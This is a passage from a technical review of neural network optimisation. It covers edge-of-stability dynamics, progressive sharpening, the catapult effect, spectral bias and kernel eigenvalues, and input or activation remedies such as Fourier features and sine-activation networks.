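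The new version needs a small lower limit on the length of the rod. Without this limit, the rod would shrink almost to nothing before the edge, whereas in a real run 32-bit rounding errors maintain a disturbance of about 10⁻⁸. Starting the worked cycle above from |x| = 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.1 would raise the peak excess sharpness from 6.3 to about 17 and make the loss spike about five times as high. Rounding errors far too small to affect the loss directly can therefore influence the size of the first spike.

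Regis and Chewi also derived the central flow from the edge coupling by replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation around the midpoint. The central flow still differs from rod flow in time scale, a distinction they take from work by Berthier. The displacement changes sign at every step, the cycle of x and y takes much longer, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Rod flow averages out only the sign changes, while the central flow also averages out the whole cycle.

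In a test on a network with two eigenvalues at the threshold, the oscillation lay along a single direction at any moment, but that direction swung back and forth between the two sharp directions. Averaged over 250 steps, the oscillation was spread over the equivalent of 1.67 directions, compared with 1.70 in the central flow. A normalised measure of the distance between the observed oscillation and the central flow's description of it fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for the 250-step average.

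Regis and Chewi also compared the flows on three small networks, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Rod flow, edge flow and the central flow all stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best on the fully connected and convolutional networks. On the vision transformer, the errors of these three flows were within a factor of two of one another, with the central flow slightly closest to gradient descent. In a longer run, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and doubled when a third did.

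These comparisons are good evidence that the flows capture the mechanism in full-batch training. But none of the three flows comes with a proof that it stays close to gradient descent on an ordinary network, and the largest network in the comparison had about 157,000 weights.

The time scales also help explain why the swings in sharpness in real networks usually die down, even though the continuous version of the rules for x and y, with constant α and β, repeats the same cycle forever. Regis and Chewi point out that the push towards higher sharpness is roughly constant only while the oscillation is small. When the oscillation is large, the cycle lengthens and decays.

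### Convergence proofs for small models

Full convergence proofs exist for much simpler losses. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies losses of the form l(xy), which depend on two weights only through their product, as in a two-layer linear network with one unit in each layer.

If l has a minimum at z\*, every pair of weights with xy = z\* is a minimum of the full loss. These minima differ in sharpness, which equals l″(z\*)(x² + y²). The weights 10 and 0.1 therefore give a much sharper minimum than the weights 1 and 1, although both pairs have the same product.

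Suppose training starts close to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The product z = xy first settles into an oscillation between two points on either side of z\*. The slope l′ has opposite signs at those points, and every two steps multiply x² + y² by approximately

1 + 2η²l′(zₜ)l′(zₜ₊₁)

This factor is less than one, so the sharpness falls until it is just below 2/η, and the weights then converge. If gradient descent acted on l(z) directly, the curvature at the minimum could not change, and the oscillation would continue forever.

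Gan proved convergence for sufficiently small learning rates and starting points near the minimum, provided that

3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0

at z\*. He calls the left-hand side the product-stability of the loss. For the loss (x²y² − 1)², with a minimum at xy = 1, it is 1,536, and Gan's formula puts the final sharpness at about 2/η − 8η. At η = 0.01, that is 199.92.

Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two classes, also meets the condition. Earlier proofs mostly covered losses modelled on squared error or required l to be symmetric about its minimum. Squared error, (xy − a)², has a product-stability of exactly zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. Other researchers have proved that gradient descent on this loss can converge from above the threshold, but the final sharpness is well below 2/η, unlike in typical networks.

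Gan then computed a many-dimensional version of product-stability for a tanh network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found large positive values at the edge of stability. These values are consistent with the theory, but the theorem covers only two weights near a minimum.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, use a slightly larger model, a deep linear network with many inputs but only one unit in each hidden layer. Trained on just two examples, it reproduces the rise in sharpness, the swings around 2/η and their gradual decay. The sharpness at which the sudden drop begins depends on numerical precision, and high precision can make the loss diverge instead of recovering. A full theory of the edge of stability may therefore have to include the small disturbances, such as rounding errors, that start the oscillation.

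### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Self-stabilisation explains what stops sharpness from rising, but not why it rises. Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive, and Gan's analysis starts with the sharpness already above the threshold.

In the two-layer version of the model that Yoo and colleagues study, the output for an input x is v(u · x), where u is a list of first-layer weights and v is a single second-layer weight. A change in u affects the output in proportion to v, so a larger v makes the loss sharper. To fit the labels from small initial weights, both u and v must grow, which increases the sharpness.

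How far they must grow depends on the data. The inputs vary strongly in some patterns across the training set and weakly in others. Let σᵢ be the strength of pattern i, in decreasing order, and dᵢ the size of the labels' component along it. The difficulty of the data set is

Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Its square root is the length of the shortest list of weights with which a linear model can fit the labels exactly. For N examples and layers of balanced size, the final sharpness is at least

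(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/N

and at most the same expression with the sum of all the dᵢ² in place of d₁².

A dataset of two examples might have pattern strengths of 10 and 1. If the labels have a component of size 1 along each pattern, Q is 1.01 and the final sharpness is about 51. If the inputs stay the same but labels of the same total size lie entirely along the stronger pattern, Q is 0.02 and the final sharpness is about 14.

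This calculation connects progressive sharpening with the modes behind spectral bias. In a linear model, σᵢ² sets the rate at which gradient descent removes error along pattern i, so the labels that raise Q most are the ones the model learns most slowly. At least in this model, a target with a large component along slow modes takes longer to fit and also leads to a sharper minimum.

Q increased with the number of examples in two-class subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and a collection of spoken commands, which fits the observation that larger data sets cause more sharpening. Yoo and colleagues report that Q also helps predict how much sharpening occurs in larger, nonlinear networks.

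Sharpening increases with depth. If D balanced layers share the growth equally, the main term of the sharpness becomes σ₁²Q^((D−1)/D)/N. With Q = 100, the factor that depends on Q is 10 for two layers and about 32 for four. Yoo and colleagues found more sharpening with depth both in their model and in tanh networks. The effect of width is less clear. In the 2021 experiments, wide networks sharpened less when trained with cross-entropy, but this trend may not hold for squared error.

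Noise works in the other direction. In the two-layer model, gradient flow preserves the imbalance C = ‖u‖² − v², counting only the part of u that affects the training outputs. Discrete steps and minibatch training slowly increase it. The final value of v² is

(√(C² + 4Q) − C)/2

so a larger imbalance means a smaller v. With Q = 1, raising C from 0 to 2 reduces v² from 1 to 0.41. This offers an explanation for the weaker sharpening that Yoo and colleagues saw with small batches, especially at high learning rates.

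Yoo and colleagues cite two other explanations. Wang and others link sharpness to the size of the output layer's weights, while Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute its rise to outlying examples that pull the weights in opposite directions. These explanations may be compatible, since examples that are hard to fit together could well require large weights.

In ordinary nonlinear networks, the hidden layers' features also change during training, whereas the single-unit model has only one feature, a weighted sum of the inputs. Cohen and colleagues describe progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained, and researchers still have to measure its strength in each nonlinear network.

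## How the two effects make training sensitive to initialisation and learning rate

The error patterns that a network fits first usually correspond to the directions in which its loss curves most sharply. These patterns, which make up the broad shape of the target, therefore limit how large the learning rate can be, but fine detail takes many steps to fit unless the learning rate is large.

### The shared eigenvalues

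Take the squared loss averaged over N training examples, L = (1/2N) Σᵢ uᵢ², where uᵢ is the error at input xᵢ. Differentiating twice gives a Hessian with two parts:

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ∇²f(xᵢ)

The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second part contains the errors, so it shrinks as the network fits the data, and it is zero for a model that is linear in its weights.

Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the output at xᵢ. The Gauss–Newton matrix is then JᵀJ/N, and the NTK is K = JJᵀ. If v is a mode of the kernel, with Kv = λv, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

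JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv)

So Jᵀv is an eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton matrix with eigenvalue λ/N. The Gauss–Newton matrix and K/N therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The vector v is a pattern of errors across the examples, and Jᵀv is the direction in weight space that corrects it.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) notes that under squared loss, the largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and the NTK are also nearly equal, up to a constant. The match is less reliable for small eigenvalues, because the second part of the Hessian can be as large as they are.

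Suppose K/N has eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and does not change. Each step multiplies the error in a mode by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue, and the stability threshold limits η to 0.02. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce each error tenfold.

| Eigenvalue | η = 0.010 | η = 0.019 | η = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 22 | Diverges |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 229 | 120 | 108 |
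| 0.1 | 2,301 | 1,211 | 1,095 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.019 to 0.021 cuts the time needed to learn the slowest mode by about 10 per cent, but it makes the run diverge because the error in the steepest mode grows tenfold every 24 steps. If eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is frequency, as they do for simple ReLU networks on a circle, a ratio of 1,000 between the largest and smallest eigenvalues corresponds to a 32-fold difference in frequency.

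The steepest mode converges fastest only if the learning rate is well below the stability limit. At 0.010, a single step removes its error completely. At 0.019, each step overshoots and leaves 90 per cent of the error with the opposite sign, so the second mode converges twice as fast. The second mode becomes the faster of the two at a learning rate of about 0.018. The usual explanation of spectral bias assumes small steps, so near the stability limit it gives the wrong order of convergence for the steepest modes.

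A limited number of steps sets a minimum usable learning rate. Reducing the slowest-decaying error tenfold within 2,000 steps requires a rate of at least 0.0115, and stability requires a rate below 0.02. If the smallest eigenvalue were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the minimum would rise to 0.023, and no constant learning rate would meet both requirements. If a different initialisation doubled all four eigenvalues, the stability limit would fall to 0.01, and a run at 0.0115 would diverge.

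Part of the spread in the Hessian's eigenvalues comes from the data. He, Liu and Tsai (2024) show in *Data-induced multiscale losses and efficient multirate gradient descent schemes* that the Hessian for the weights into one first-layer unit is roughly a multiple of the inputs' covariance matrix. If the data spread 30 times less along one input direction than along another, the loss has about 900 times less curvature in that direction. They trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and measured these Hessians at test accuracies of about 30 and 50 per cent. Both times, the eigenvalues fell off in the same way as those of the data's covariance matrix.

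They also point out that the training loss hardly depends on the directions in which the inputs vary least. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned whatever depends on those directions.

### How the kernel changes at the edge

A fixed kernel cannot describe training at the edge of stability, where the oscillation changes the weights enough to lower the sharpness. Jiang and her co-authors measured what happens to the kernel's modes there. For a vector of labels y, they define the alignment between the kernel and the target as

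yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The alignment is high if the labels lie mostly along modes with large eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits quickly. With the four eigenvalues above, it is 0.995 for labels that lie entirely along the steepest mode and 0.28 for labels spread equally over all four.

The researchers trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using full-batch gradient descent at several learning rates. They started each network from the same weights in every run and stopped training at roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates led to higher final alignment, with more of the target lying along the leading modes.

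The alignment increased mainly while the sharpness was falling. Over 48 training steps of the four-layer network, it rose by 0.057 during the 12 steps in which the sharpness fell and dropped by 0.015 during the other 36. The transformer showed the same pattern over 295 steps: its alignment rose by 0.021 during the 55 steps in which the sharpness fell and dropped by 0.010 during the rest.

A two-layer linear network with a simplified weight structure suggests why. Its outputs on the training set are cv, where c is the size of the second layer and v is a vector determined by the first layer and the data. Its kernel is

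K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

where the columns of X are the inputs. Once the outputs match the labels, v equals y/c. Reducing c then shrinks the first term, which depends only on the inputs, and enlarges the second, which points exactly along the target. If the first term dominates the sharpness, an oscillation that lowers the sharpness by reducing c also aligns the kernel with the target. Jiang and colleagues analyse this model in detail and conclude that falling sharpness helps cause the higher alignment. In a separate test, adding a sharpness penalty to gradient flow also raised it.

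For spectral bias, this means that a network trained at a large learning rate may learn a target faster than its kernel at initialisation predicts. But the alignment measure does not distinguish low frequencies from high ones, so the extra alignment could come entirely from the target's low-frequency part.

### Unequal effects across the data

The learning rate also affects which examples a network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One branch kept the learning rate and stayed at the edge. The other halved it, which doubled the threshold and let training leave the edge for a while. They compared the branches at equal values of the learning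 rate times the number of steps, so that the second branch would not look slower just because its steps were smaller.

They followed four groups of 50 examples:

- typical images close to the average of their class
- images near the boundary between the classes
- images pushed far away from the other class, with correct labels
- typical images with the wrong label

With squared error, the network fitted the distant and the mislabelled images faster at the edge of stability, and the typical and boundary images faster away from it.

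The central flow offers an explanation. At the edge it adds a movement towards lower sharpness, −(α/β)∇S, to the ordinary gradient step. To first order, this extra movement changes the loss ℓ of a group of examples at a rate proportional to

−(α/β) ∇ℓ · ∇S

A group therefore benefits if the movement that lowers the sharpness also lowers the group's loss. The researchers used the top eigenvector of the Hessian as a practical substitute for ∇S and measured how closely each group's gradient aligned with it. As training approached the edge of stability, this alignment came close to its maximum of 1 for the distant images but stayed below 0.2 for the boundary images.

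The benefit depended on the direction in which the images were moved, not just the distance. When the researchers moved each of these images equally far but in a random direction, the group's gradient no longer aligned with the top eigenvector, and most of the difference between the branches disappeared. The benefit also requires the gradient to stay large. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient for images that the network already classifies confidently, and with this loss the benefit moved to the mislabelled images.

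The distant images were artificial, and their pixel values could fall outside the normal range. In the unaltered data, the correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the top eigenvector was −0.11 before training reached the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge. The pattern therefore seems to exist more weakly in natural images. It also weakened as the number of classes grew.

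### The catapult

Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness to the threshold, but a network can also start above it. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* that training then either diverges or moves quickly into a flatter region. They call the second outcome the catapult effect.

Their simplest model is a linear network with one hidden layer of n units, trained on a single example with input 1 and label 0. Its output is f = (v · u)/√n, where u and v are the two layers' weights, and its loss is f²/2. The NTK is a single number,

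λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

which also measures the curvature. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, λ starts near 2. One gradient step changes the output and the curvature as follows:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

These equations are exact. For a very wide network there are three possibilities:

- If η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, f shrinks before λ has changed noticeably, and the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel.
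- If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f grows at first. Because ηλ − 4 is negative, the growing output reduces λ until training is stable.
- If η is above 4/λ₀, the growing output increases λ, and training diverges.

The table shows training in the second case, with n = 1,000, η = 1.25, λ₀ = 2 and an initial output of 1. Training is stable once λ is below 2/η, which is 1.6 here.

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
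|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 11.8 | 1.96 |
| 7 | −10.5 | 54.8 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 42.8 | 1.38 |
| 11 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

The loss grows about a hundredfold before it falls, and the curvature λ ends at half its initial value, well below the threshold. The terms that reduce λ are divided by the width n, so a wider network needs a larger output f before they take effect. Since f grows exponentially, the delay increases only with the logarithm of n. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change in behaviour at a learning rate of 2/λ₀ to a phase transition, because the change becomes more abrupt as the width increases.

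In experiments with squared error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the curvature stayed constant at learning rates below 2/λ₀ and fell at higher ones, as the model predicts. The initial spike in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. But ReLU networks could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the model's limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may have another way of reducing curvature.

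### What determines the initial sharpness

In the catapult model, multiplying all the initial weights by 1.5 multiplies λ₀ by 2.25, from 2 to 4.5. With the original weights, the catapult range begins at a learning rate of 1, so training at 0.9 is stable. With the larger weights, the maximum learning rate is 0.89, so training at 0.9 diverges. A moderate change in weight scale can therefore take training from stable to divergent, skipping the catapult range.

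Ordinary networks can show the opposite trend. In the rescaling experiments in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, larger initial weights allowed larger learning rates. The effect of weight scale therefore has to be measured for each type of network and loss.

Parameterisation, the way the network's formula and its initial weights depend on width, also affects the sharpness. Suppose the catapult model drops the factor 1/√n from its output and instead starts with second-layer weights that are smaller by the same factor. The initial outputs have the same distribution as before, but the gradients change, and the curvature becomes ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², which is about n + 1. For 1,000 units, the catapult then begins at a learning rate of about 0.002 instead of 1, so two programs that start with equivalent functions can need learning rates that differ by a factor of 500.

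*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) analyses the same kind of two-layer model, again with a single training example. The model reproduces both an early fall in sharpness and progressive sharpening, and the initialisation and parameterisation strongly influence which occurs. At the edge of stability, raising the learning rate changes the oscillation between two values into a cycle of four, then eight, and eventually into chaos.

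Depth increases the sharpness at the end of training. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied L-layer linear networks that have to reproduce a given matrix. At the minimum where all layers are equally strong, which is also the flattest, the sharpness is

Lσ^(2 − 2/L)

where σ is the largest singular value of the target matrix, the factor by which it stretches its most strongly stretched direction. For σ = 5 the sharpness is 10 with two layers, 26 with three and 181 with ten. The largest learning rate that is stable at this minimum falls from 0.2 to 0.078 and then to 0.011.

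The formula also applies to the target's smaller singular values, so the learning rate determines how many directions oscillate. For a three-layer network and singular values of 5 and 4.5, the learning rate limits are about 0.078 and 0.090. At 0.085 only the first direction oscillates, and at 0.095 both do.

In this model, a learning rate above the threshold can also make the initialisation matter less. Gradient flow preserves the difference in strength between the layers, so the final weights still reflect the starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues proved that gradient descent shrinks this difference if the initial weights are small enough and the learning rate is between 2/S and 2.83/S, where S is the sharpness given above. The oscillation then gradually carries the network to the flattest minimum.

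### Width, depth and the onset of the catapult

Writing the learning rate as η = c/S₀, where S₀ is the sharpness at initialisation, makes it comparable between networks. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks*, use this form to look for the values of c at which early training changes. On a quadratic loss, the only such value would be 2. They train networks with minibatch SGD and measure three values of c for each: the smallest at which the loss initially rises, the smallest at which the sharpness also initially rises, and the largest at which training does not diverge.

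| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | Loss rises from | Sharpness rises from | Largest c without divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.8 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| 10 layers, 128 channels | 36.8 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

The wider, shallower network can train at learning rates up to six times the one at which its loss first spikes, compared with only 1.3 times for the deeper, narrower network. An early spike in the loss is therefore a useful warning in the first network, but in the second it means the learning rate is already close to causing divergence.

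The critical values also depend on the random initial weights and the order of the batches, and they vary more as networks become deeper or narrower. In fully connected networks deeper than about one-sixteenth of their width, this variation hid the underlying pattern. A learning rate close to the limit can therefore work with one random seed and fail with another, even if the architecture and the distribution of initial weights are the same.

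With squared error, the sharpness already starts to drop substantially at c ≈ 2 in both deep and shallow networks. In deep or narrow networks, this leaves a range of learning rates at which the sharpness falls early in training without a spike in the loss. Width matters because, in the catapult equations, the positive term η²f²/n is no longer negligible when the network is narrow. It partly cancels the factor that makes the output grow, so the loss rises only at a larger η.

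That term depends on the initial output f. To test its role, Kalra and Barkeshli made the output start at zero, either by subtracting the initial output or by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The critical value for the loss spike then no longer depended on width or depth. With cross-entropy, the loss spike started at a larger c, about 4 or more.

A catapult does not always move the network from one valley of the loss into another. For learning rates not far above the rate at which the loss starts to spike, the researchers found no rise in the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after the catapult. The network had passed through higher losses to get to a point it could have reached without any rise in the loss.

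### Three learning-rate regimes

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to the point where training breaks down. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images and ten optimisers without preconditioning. Each run lasted 200,000 steps, and all runs of a given network started from the same weights.

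With momentum of β = 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as those of plain gradient descent. Lee and Lee multiply the learning rate by this factor to get an effective learning rate h, and find three regimes as h increases:

- At low rates, the final sharpness falls as h increases, and training reduces the loss only slightly.
- At medium rates, the final sharpness rises with h, and the loss falls much further.
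- At high rates, the sharpness settles at the optimiser's stability threshold and falls in proportion to 1/h.

In the first two regimes, all ten optimisers gave nearly the same curve for a given network, but the curve's shape differed between networks. A plausible reason is that these runs all follow the same gradient-flow path. Every run had the same number of steps, so training with a smaller h stopped at an earlier point on the path. The borders between these regimes would then shift with the length of training.

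The optimiser matters once a run reaches the edge. At the same effective learning rate and with β = 0.9, the threshold is about seven times as high for Nesterov momentum as for plain gradient descent, and 19 times as high for Polyak momentum. All three make progress at the same speed below the edge, but plain gradient descent reaches it much sooner.

Lee and Lee also note that progressive sharpening does not always occur. If the learning rate is high enough to put the threshold below the initial sharpness, the sharpness settles below its initial value. The catapult is an example of this, and it is one reason practitioners use warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

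Near the threshold, a small change in the learning rate may greatly change the loss curve but have little effect on the trained network. In *The instabilities of large learning rate training*, Wang and Roberts (2023) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, from the same initial weights at different learning rates. Training became unstable at 0.03. At 0.05 the loss spiked and recovered, but the gradients and the sharpest directions of the Hessian stayed similar to those of a stable run at 0.01. This similarity decreased at higher rates and almost disappeared above 0.20.

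### Which large learning rates give good models

Lewkowycz and colleagues usually found the highest test accuracy at learning rates above 2/λ₀ and close to the maximum, where a small further increase could sharply reduce accuracy. Part of the advantage of large learning rates came from giving every run the same number of steps, which left runs with small learning rates less fully trained.

To correct for this, they also compared runs with equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps, and finished each run at the same small learning rate. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 then reached about the same accuracy at every learning rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature. A wide residual network still did best at learning rates above 2/λ₀. Large learning rates can thus speed up training and, for some networks but not all, also improve the final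 model.

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) give a more precise range for the best initial learning rate. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data at a constant rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights from several points in training. To keep the effective step size constant, they made the network's output independent of the overall scale of its weights and held that scale fixed.

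The best results came from a narrow range of initial rates just above the convergence threshold, the rate above which the training loss levels off instead of approaching zero. When training started in this range, the later, smaller rate hardly mattered, and the resulting models were more accurate than any trained at a constant rate below the threshold. Higher initial rates gave worse results, which again depended on the later rate. Gradually lowering the rate through the best range largely made up for starting too high, so a good schedule makes the initial rate less critical.

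An ordinary residual network with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation showed the same pattern, with a less clear border and a best accuracy of about 95 per cent. The convergence threshold in these experiments differs from the stability threshold, because sampling noise can keep the training loss above zero and a network at the edge of stability under full-batch gradient descent can still converge.

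### Evidence on the joint effect

The link between the two effects is exact in a linear model, where the same eigenvalues determine the stability limit and the learning speeds. In that model, spectral bias and the instability both follow from the large condition number, and neither causes the other. Some arguments for training in stages treat spectral bias, the edge of stability and ill-conditioning as three separate causes of difficult training, which partly counts the same cause more than once.

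Much of the sensitivity does not require spectral bias. The catapult model has one training example and therefore only one mode, so it has no high frequencies to learn slowly, yet its behaviour changes qualitatively at learning rates of 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. Spectral bias adds a reason to train near these limits, because fine detail takes too long to learn at lower rates.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues came closest to measuring a joint effect in nonlinear networks. They split the CIFAR-10 test images into four bands of image frequency: the constant background colour, frequencies 1 to 8, 9 to 24, and 25 to 32. They tested each trained network on images containing only one band. Networks trained at low learning rates relied about equally on all the bands, with a slight preference for background colour and low frequencies. In the best range of initial learning rates, accuracy was much higher on the 9-to-24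 band than on the others. This advantage shrank at still higher rates.

This experiment shows that the learning rate affects which image frequencies a classifier uses. It provides little evidence about spectral bias in the strict sense, which concerns response frequencies. The experiment also did not track sharpness against 2/η, so it cannot establish whether the edge of stability caused the change.

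Two arguments lead to different predictions about how oscillation at the edge of stability affects fine detail. With a fixed kernel, the weights oscillate along the steepest mode, which is usually a smooth pattern, so the error would be mostly low-frequency. But random changes to a trained network's weights damage its high frequencies first, and an oscillation that also disturbs other directions might do the same. Testing these predictions would require tracking both the sharpness and the individual frequencies of a known target across a range of learning rates, which none of the studies in this section did.

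## Remedies that change the inputs, activations or loss

If a network learns high frequencies slowly because their kernel eigenvalues are small, one remedy is to make those eigenvalues larger. Changing the inputs or the activation function changes the kernel. Changing the loss leaves the kernel alone but can weight high-frequency errors more heavily, which has a similar effect on learning speed. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) notes that researchers usually justify these methods for coordinate networks by intuition about the architecture, without a unified analysis of how they affect training. The eigenvalues explain most of the methods reasonably well, as well as some of their drawbacks.

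### Fourier features

A coordinate network normally receives a position v, such as the two coordinates of a pixel, as its input. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replaced the position with a list of cosines and sines:

γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)]

Each row bⱼ of the matrix B is a frequency. In the version that worked best, the entries of B are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and they stay fixed during training. A larger σ, called the bandwidth parameter, tends to produce higher frequencies.

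The inner product of two mapped points depends only on the difference between their positions:

γ(v) · γ(v′) = Σⱼ cos(2πbⱼ · (v − v′))

With many random frequencies, this sum is close to a multiple of exp(−2π²σ²‖v − v′‖²). If training changes only a single layer of output weights on top of the map, the sum is also the NTK. In one dimension, its eigenvalue at frequency k is then roughly proportional to

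exp(−k²/2σ²)/σ

Frequency 10 takes about 245 times as long to learn as frequency 1 with σ = 3, but only 1.6 times as long with σ = 10. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) tested a similar kernel prediction on a two-layer network and found that a smaller σ did slow the learning of high frequencies.

The nonlinear layers of a deeper network placed after the Fourier feature map spread the effect of each frequency over neighbouring frequencies. Tancik and colleagues found that deeper networks needed fewer features as a result. For a four-layer tanh network, *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) shows that the kernel's leading eigenvector moves to higher frequencies as σ increases. A large σ can therefore make the network learn a high frequency fastest.

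Tancik and colleagues measured the benefit by training networks with four kinds of input, tuning the frequency scale separately for each task. In the image tasks, they trained each network on a quarter of the pixels and tested it on the rest. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where an increase of 10 dB means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error.

| Input | Photographs | Images of text | Brain MRI | 3D scenes |
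|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 19.32 | 18.40 | 26.14 | 22.41 |
| One sine and cosine per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 | 28.58 | 23.16 |
| Sines and cosines at fixed, widening intervals | 24.95 | 27.57 | 32.23 | 25.28 |
| Random Fourier features | 25.57 | 30.47 | 34.51 | 25.48 |

Random features reduced the squared error to about a quarter on photographs and about a sixteenth on images of text, which have many sharp edges. Their advantage over frequencies at fixed intervals was small for photographs and 3D scenes. The fixed frequencies all point along the coordinate axes, so they suit some images better than others.

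The network underfits if σ is too small, because the high-frequency eigenvalues are tiny, and overfits if σ is too large. With 32 evenly spaced training points between 0 and 1, for example, the kernel between neighbouring points is 98 per cent of its peak value when σ = 1, so each point strongly influences the output at its neighbours. When σ = 10, it is only 15 per cent, so the training data constrain the function between the points much less.

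Tancik and colleagues saw both failures when they trained networks on random one-dimensional signals. They drew the input map's frequencies from four differently shaped distributions, and the test error depended almost entirely on the standard deviation of the frequencies. In a related experiment with 32 training points, they gave the higher frequencies more weight in the input map. Training error fell steadily as the weight increased, but test error fell only up to an intermediate weighting and then rose.

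### Sine activations

A second way to put high frequencies into the kernel is to replace the ReLU with a sine. Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, called such a network a SIREN. Its first layer computes

sin(ω₀Wx + b)

where ω₀ is a frequency factor, which they set to 30 in all their experiments. For inputs between −1 and 1, a unit with weight 1 then completes about 9.5 cycles. The output's derivatives with respect to the weights contain these fast waves, so the kernel has substantial eigenvalues at their frequencies from the start.

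Sine activations need suitable initial weights to counter spectral bias. Hong and colleagues point out that if all the units have the same frequency and differ only in phase, their outputs are combinations of just two functions, sin x and cos x. They also observed spectral bias in networks with sine activations.

A SIREN needs a particular initialisation to remain trainable when it has many layers. Its hidden layers start with weights drawn evenly from the range

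−√(6/n) to √(6/n)

where n is the number of inputs to the unit. These weights have a variance of 2/n. The output of a sine unit whose phase varies widely has a variance of about ½, so a weighted sum of n such outputs has variance n × (2/n) × ½ = 1. Every sine in the hidden layers therefore receives inputs of about the same size, regardless of depth. Sitzmann and colleagues found that inputs smaller than π leave the frequencies nearly unchanged, while larger ones raise them. With this initialisation, frequencies grow only slowly from layer to layer. Uniform weights that they had not chosen in this way gave poor accuracy and slow convergence.

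On a 300-frame video, a SIREN averaged nearly 30 dB, about 5 dB better than a ReLU network, which means its squared error was roughly a third as large. On a single photograph, a ReLU network with sines and cosines as inputs also reproduced the image accurately, but only the SIREN also reproduced the image's derivatives. Sine activations are particularly suitable for differential equations because the derivative of a sine is a phase-shifted sine, whereas the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere.

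### Multi-scale networks

Multi-scale networks make a high frequency look like a low one by stretching the input. A wave with frequency 32 in x has frequency 1 if the input is 32x. Liu, Cai and Xu (2020), in *Multi-scale Deep Neural Network (MscaleDNN) for Solving Poisson-Boltzmann Equation in Complex Domains*, feed scaled copies of the input to parallel subnetworks and add the results:

f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(2x) + f₃(4x) + … + f₆(32x)

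The whole network's kernel is the sum of its subnetworks' kernels. Suppose that an unscaled subnetwork has eigenvalue 1/(1 + k²) at frequency k. In one dimension, multiplying its input by a changes the eigenvalue to a/(a² + k²). On its own, the unscaled subnetwork would learn frequency 32 about 512 times more slowly than frequency 1. With all six scales, the network would still learn it 32 times more slowly.

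Xu and colleagues review a more detailed analysis of a two-layer network with sine activations, which reaches the similar conclusion that each added scale widens the range of frequencies at which the error decays quickly. The analysis assumes infinite width and a vanishing learning rate, so it does not cover stability.

Liu and colleagues tested their multi-scale network on the Poisson–Boltzmann equation, which describes the electric potential around molecules in a salt solution. In one three-dimensional problem, the exact solution was a product of sine waves with different frequencies in the three directions. An ordinary network's error barely changed during training, while the multi-scale network's error fell substantially.

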